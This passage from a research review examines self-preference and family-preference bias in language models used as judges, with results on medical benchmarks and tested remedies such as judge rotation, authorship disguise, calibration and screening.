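The table's first two columns of numbers are calculated from the rank bias and from the share of rival answers that each judge placed below its own. The score bias is the judge's average score for its own answers minus the other judges' average for the same answers.

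| Model | Average place, own verdict | Average place, other judges | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
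| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). A bias this large could change the result of a benchmark with a single judge. GPT-5.6 Sol comes fifth when the other judges rank it. If Sol were the only judge, it would come first or second, because it gave itself an average place of 1.7, and three models cannot all average 1.7 or better.

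Ansari and colleagues treat differences in bias as a property of each judge, but a model that already ranks high has little room to raise its own rank. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could gain at most about one place by ranking itself first. It did so almost every time, and its bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum. If it were compared with stronger models, its measured bias might be larger or might disappear.

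A judge's scores and ranks can suggest opposite biases toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of their rivals. Terra evidently grades strictly, and grades other models' answers even more strictly than its own. When one judge grades a whole leaderboard, its strictness lowers all the scores together, so rank bias is a better measure of its effect on the order.

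The study also measured family preference. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's verdict on itself, so it does not show whether a judge favours its relative. Their two averages together do allow an estimate. Let s be a judge's lift for its own answer and r its lift for its relative's, both measured against the six judges from other families. Then

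(s + r) / 2 = 1.27 and s − r/7 = 1.22,

where r/7 appears because the relative is one of the seven other judges. The solution is s = 1.39 and r = 1.16. On this estimate, judges favoured their relatives' answers almost as much as their own.

Both numbers overstate the bonus, for the same reason as in the four-family panel. Correcting for this leaves a bonus of about 1.1 places for a judge's own answer and 0.8 for its relative's. The calculation assumes that the published averages weight all judges equally. It also averages across four families, which may differ a good deal.

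In a test on 100 of the questions without the five criteria, the average bias was still 1.26 places, so the wording of the rubric did not create it. When every answer was labelled with its model's name in a test on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Chae and colleagues had found that labels changed scores considerably, but their label identified the text as the judge's own. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does that only if the judge can recognise the name as its own.

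The bias was smaller in a second setting. The eight models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, and then ranked the conversations. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations lengthened from two turns to eight. Longer answers also ranked higher in both settings. On the physicians' questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places.

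Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so the results do not show which judges are right. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged it once. The finding matters most for OpenAI's models, which showed the two largest biases and, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite, are the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

### A developer's benchmark for its own products

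HealthBench Professional is a later benchmark from OpenAI, which also developed the grader and the tested models. It has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) identifies GPT-5.4 as the grader OpenAI used and lists the scores OpenAI published. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The benchmark is also used more widely, including in the collection of healthcare tests in *InclusionMed* (2026).

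This arrangement is public, so readers can take it into account, and it does not alone show that the scores are wrong. The gap between OpenAI's two systems probably does not reflect family preference, because a bonus for the family would raise both scores. GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over physicians is less secure, because it is about as large as the bonus GPT-5 added to its own score on the original HealthBench. The benchmark and the model are different, so the same bonus may not apply, but the lead is small enough that a similar bonus could explain it. A preference for machine-written text, shared across models, could also lower the physicians' score.

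Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which built a medical system on Google's Gemini models. The system scored 62.7 under the GPT-5.4 grader, ahead of ChatGPT for Clinicians. The lead is within the margin of error, and the company was testing its own product, but the result shows that a system built on a rival's models could get a top score from OpenAI's grader.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the system instead, its score was 65.9. For an earlier version the difference was larger, with 66.0 from Gemini and 58.5 from a GPT-5 grader. This could be family preference, or Gemini may simply be more generous to everyone. The two explanations would be easy to separate if Gemini also graded an OpenAI system:

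family effect = (Gemini's score − GPT's score for the Gemini-based system) − (Gemini's score − GPT's score for the OpenAI system).

The subtraction cancels out general leniency. The result would combine both graders' biases, as the preference leakage score does. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report no Gemini grades for OpenAI's systems. They conclude only that the choice of grader adds variability and that benchmarks should use several graders.

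Other choices in the test set-up moved the score about as much as the grader did. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question. The standard test program passes on only the last message, so the system may see a request for a table but not what the table should contain. Passing on the whole conversation raised the TietAI system's score by 5.0 points with the Gemini grader and 6.3 with the GPT-5 grader. OpenAI had not documented how it handled these cases for ChatGPT for Clinicians. A lead of 3.7 points could therefore come from the grader, the missing messages or better answers, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

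## Remedies that have been tested

Using several graders, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend, can multiply the cost of a benchmark, and it doesn't help if all the graders share a preference. Other remedies hide who wrote the text, correct the judge's verdicts, or check them against something other than a model. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on evaluation.

### Rotating the judges

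In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) use a panel of judges without making any extra calls. They shuffle the benchmark's questions and rotate through the judges in a fixed order, with one judge scoring each answer. Shuffling prevents one judge from getting all the questions on one topic.

For any one tested model, they write each score as

score = panel average + question effect + answer effect + judge offset + noise.

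A judge's offset for a model is the judge's average score for that model minus the whole panel's average. The offsets add up to zero by definition, so they cancel if each judge scores the same number of answers. They also cancel if every judge scores every answer, but with five judges and a fixed number of calls, only a fifth as many answers can be scored. Choosing a judge at random for each answer cancels them only approximately.

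Zhu and colleagues used five models as both candidates and judges: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MT-Bench, every judge scored ten answers from each model to each of the 80 questions, and the researchers used the resulting ranking as the reference. They then drew 5,000 smaller samples with five calls per question.

| Who judges | Rank correlation with the full panel | Wrong model in first place (%) |
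|---|---|---|
| one judge for everything | 0.716 | 51.3 |
| a random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 32.8 |
| all five judges on one answer | 0.969 | 27.2 |
| rotation | 0.980 | 20.0 |

On MindEval, a test of simulated mental-health conversations, a single judge put the wrong model first in 20% of samples, while all three ways of mixing judges put the right model first in every sample.

"Wrong" here means different from the full panel, which may also be biased. On MT-Bench, the panel placed Gemini ahead of GPT-5.2 by 0.03 points out of 10. Four of the five judges placed Gemini ahead by 0.11 to 0.19 points, but the fifth, GPT-5.2, scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini's. Without GPT-5.2's scores, Gemini's lead would have been 0.16 points. GPT-5.2's scores may have been accurate, but if they reflected self-preference, rotation reproduces that bias because the panel average includes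 them.

Rotating judges leaves some bias in the scores. In a hypothetical example, a panel of three judges, from the Alder, Birch and Cedar families, scores three answers that all deserve a 6. All three judges add 0.6 to machine-written text, and the Alder judge adds another 0.9 to answers from its own family.

| Answer by | Alder judge | Birch judge | Cedar judge | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
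| Alder model | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Birch model | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| human writer | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

For the Alder answer, the judges' offsets from the panel average are +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero. The average is still 0.3 too high compared with the Birch answer's, and this excess is a third of the Alder judge's family preference. With nine judges and only one from Alder, the excess would fall to 0.1. The human writer's disadvantage would stay at 0.6 however many judges were added, as long as they all shared the preference for machine text.

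A panel can leave out a judge's verdicts on its own family, which would put the Alder and Birch answers level at 6.6. But this skews the comparison if the judges differ in strictness. If the Alder judge also marked every answer one point lower than the others did, leaving it out only for Alder's answers would put Alder a third of a point ahead. The evaluator would have to estimate each judge's strictness first, and strictness can change with the task. For example, Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

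### Hiding who wrote the answer

If judges favour text they recognise as their own, disguising the text should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a reason, and a judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

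A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. In a blind comparison of 500 answers with their edited versions, human raters found no difference in quality. The table gives the results for four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Right when its own answer was wrong, before (%) | After (%) | Self-recognition, before (%) | After (%) | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
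|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | +2.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 | +0.1 |

The gains are modest, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The edit can also do harm when the judge's own answer was right. Overall accuracy, which includes those cases, fell for three of the nine judges, most of all for DeepSeek-V3 (−2.8%), one of the strongest judges.

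It is less clear that the edit works by hiding authorship. Mistral gained the most in accuracy, although its self-recognition was already very low and hardly changed. Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison for three of the judges with their control for poor judging, and only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chose their own less often, so they had no measurable self-preference to remove, yet Mahbub and Feng found that the edit helped every judge. However, the edit affected judges more when the answer was their own than when it came from another model. That would also fit the familiarity explanation, since an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

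A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in its own style, instead made the judge favour its own wrong answers more than before. Mahbub and Feng conclude that with no difference in style left, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. To test this, they attached a reason written by the judge to the other model's correct option, and the three stronger judges then chose that option more often. Both style and agreement therefore affect the judge's choice. The paraphrasing may also have weakened the other model's argument, because a judge that disagrees with an argument may not restate it well.

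Removing names and changing words leaves much of an answer intact, including its conclusion, choice of examples and order of points. Chae and colleagues' classifier could often identify a model solely from which ready-made sentences it had chosen. Programs may be easier to disguise, because their code can change while their behaviour stays the same. When a Llama 3.3 70B judge compared its own failed programs with GPT-4o's correct ones, its accuracy rose from 39% to 50% after another model restyled the code. Some of the other comparisons involved only a handful of programs.

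Benchmark designers could not use the word swap as tested, because Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's own answer. Treating all candidates alike would require editing every answer, a case they leave to future work.

### Correcting the verdicts

Another approach is to adjust the judge's verdicts rather than the answers. Li and colleagues compared ways of doing this in their test against human labels. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the answer linked to its student models minus the rate at which it wrongly picks the other one. GPT-4's error bias started at 17.8 points. Telling the judge to be impartial left it at 18.3 and paraphrasing left it at 18.7, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it slightly, to 15.6.

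Calibration estimates the bias on held-out comparisons and subtracts it from later verdicts:

corrected log-odds = judge's log-odds for the related answer − estimated bias.

Using one bias estimate for all comparisons raised the error bias to 20.7. Estimating the bias separately for each kind of comparison, from similar held-out cases, cut the error bias to 7.3. A single correction can fail this way if the judge's bias is strong on some tasks and weak or reversed on others.

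A lower error bias doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Suppose the judge wrongly picks the related answer 30% of the time and the other answer 12.2% of the time. Calibration could shrink the difference to 7.3 percentage points by lowering the first rate to 19.5%, or by raising the second to 22.7%, which would just add errors against the related answer. Tests of calibration therefore have to measure accuracy as well. The method also requires the evaluator to know which answers come from related models.

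The same paper found that neutralising style roughly halved leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, but that experiment measured how far two judges disagreed, while the paraphrasing experiment compared a judge with people. Both results can hold, because rewriting two answers until they look alike can reduce disagreement between judges without bringing either closer to human opinion.

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed prompting the judge to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving a verdict. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression more easily than five narrow comparisons. In four judges with high self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes slightly increased the bias.

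Most of that improvement came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, whose bias fell by 69.9%. That leaves an average reduction of between 10% and 19% for the other three judges, depending on how the researchers averaged. Their bias would still be about 0.15 to 0.17, roughly twice the 0.08 that the paper treats as acceptable. It is also unclear what the judges did differently. The paper describes the verdict as a majority vote over the five qualities, but the published prompt requires an overall decision and allows only a single letter as output. A judge that follows the prompt doesn't write down the five comparisons, so readers can't check whether its verdict matches the majority.

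Yang and colleagues' measure of bias further complicates the result. Their baseline is how often the judge, comparing pairs of other models' answers, picks a designated answer in both orders. Since either answer can be the designated one, this is about half of the judge's consistent verdicts. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order, but not for answers that judges generally favor. If every judge favored LongCat's answers, LongCat's preference for them would still count as self-preference.

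Choosing a different judge may be simpler than correcting a biased one. Of the 20 models tested, only three were both good at spotting better answers and close to neutral about their own. One of them, DeepSeek-V3-0324, had a bias of 0.024, but the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 0.226. Evaluators would therefore have to screen each new version of a judge. A judge with low self-preference may also still favor answers from related models, which the study did not measure separately.

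### Human labels, checkable tasks and records

Human labels can reveal a preference that all model judges share, but detecting a small bias takes many labels. If a judge and human raters disagree on 30% of comparisons, 400 labelled comparisons are enough to estimate the judge's net bias to within about 5 points either way. That margin is about as large as the family bonus in the four-family panel. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,900 comparisons. Yang and colleagues assume three annotators per item and $25 an hour. At those rates, 400 comparisons would cost $1,000 to $1,500, and 2,900 would cost roughly $7,000 to $11,000. Calibrating each kind of task separately multiplies the cost.

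Tasks with a checkable answer cost much less to label, but they cannot show how a judge treats essays or advice.

Records of which models wrote, labelled or filtered the training data would let an evaluator choose an unrelated judge, though they do not remove any bias themselves. Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all used GPT-4 as the judge, included models trained on GPT output. They also note that developers have publicly documented few pairs of generator and student models. A useful record would give each model's share of the data as well as its name, because leakage grows with that share.

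Li and colleagues suggest that where no record exists, a detector could estimate how closely a judge and a student are related, and evaluators could discount the judge's verdict accordingly. Their classifier had to distinguish only three sources, and each student had learned from just one of them, whereas real training sets mix text from many models. No one has yet tested whether records or detectors make scores fairer.

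### Using the remedies on training data

None of the experiments with rotation, disguised text, calibration or separate qualities trained a model on the corrected verdicts. Most of these methods could be used to select training data, but some would need changes.

Judge rotation has to work differently in preference training, where the student learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. If a lenient judge scored one answer and a strict judge the other, the student would learn the difference in strictness as if it were a difference in quality. One judge should therefore score all the answers to a prompt, and the judge should change between prompts. Each judge's preference for its own model family would then influence only some of the data, but a preference for machine text that all the judges share would still influence all of it.

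A judge could rate copies rewritten to disguise their style while the student model trains on the originals. In pretraining, a developer would have to rewrite only the sample of pages that a language model rates, not the billions that the quality classifier scores afterwards. If the ratings no longer depended on style, the classifier trained on them would be less likely to favor particular styles. Rewriting 450,000 pages, the size of FineWeb-Edu's sample, would still add to the cost, and the rewriting model could introduce its own preferences.

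Correcting for authorship is useful only when the candidates come from different models, since a correction applied equally to every candidate cancels out. Even then, too large a correction would train the student to avoid the related model's style. Yang and colleagues recommend screening judges for bias before using their preferences in training, but they did not test whether screening produces a less biased student.

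Most of the evidence from training experiments concerns remedies that use information from outside the model. Answer keys kept self-rewarding models from reinforcing their mistakes, and mixing in reference data limited drift over repeated rounds of selection. CREAM, which gives less weight to a model's rankings when successive versions of the model disagree, helped in some experiments and failed in others. Researchers could test the remaining remedies by training two copies of a student model on the same candidate answers, one with a judge's original verdicts and one with corrected verdicts, and having people compare the results.
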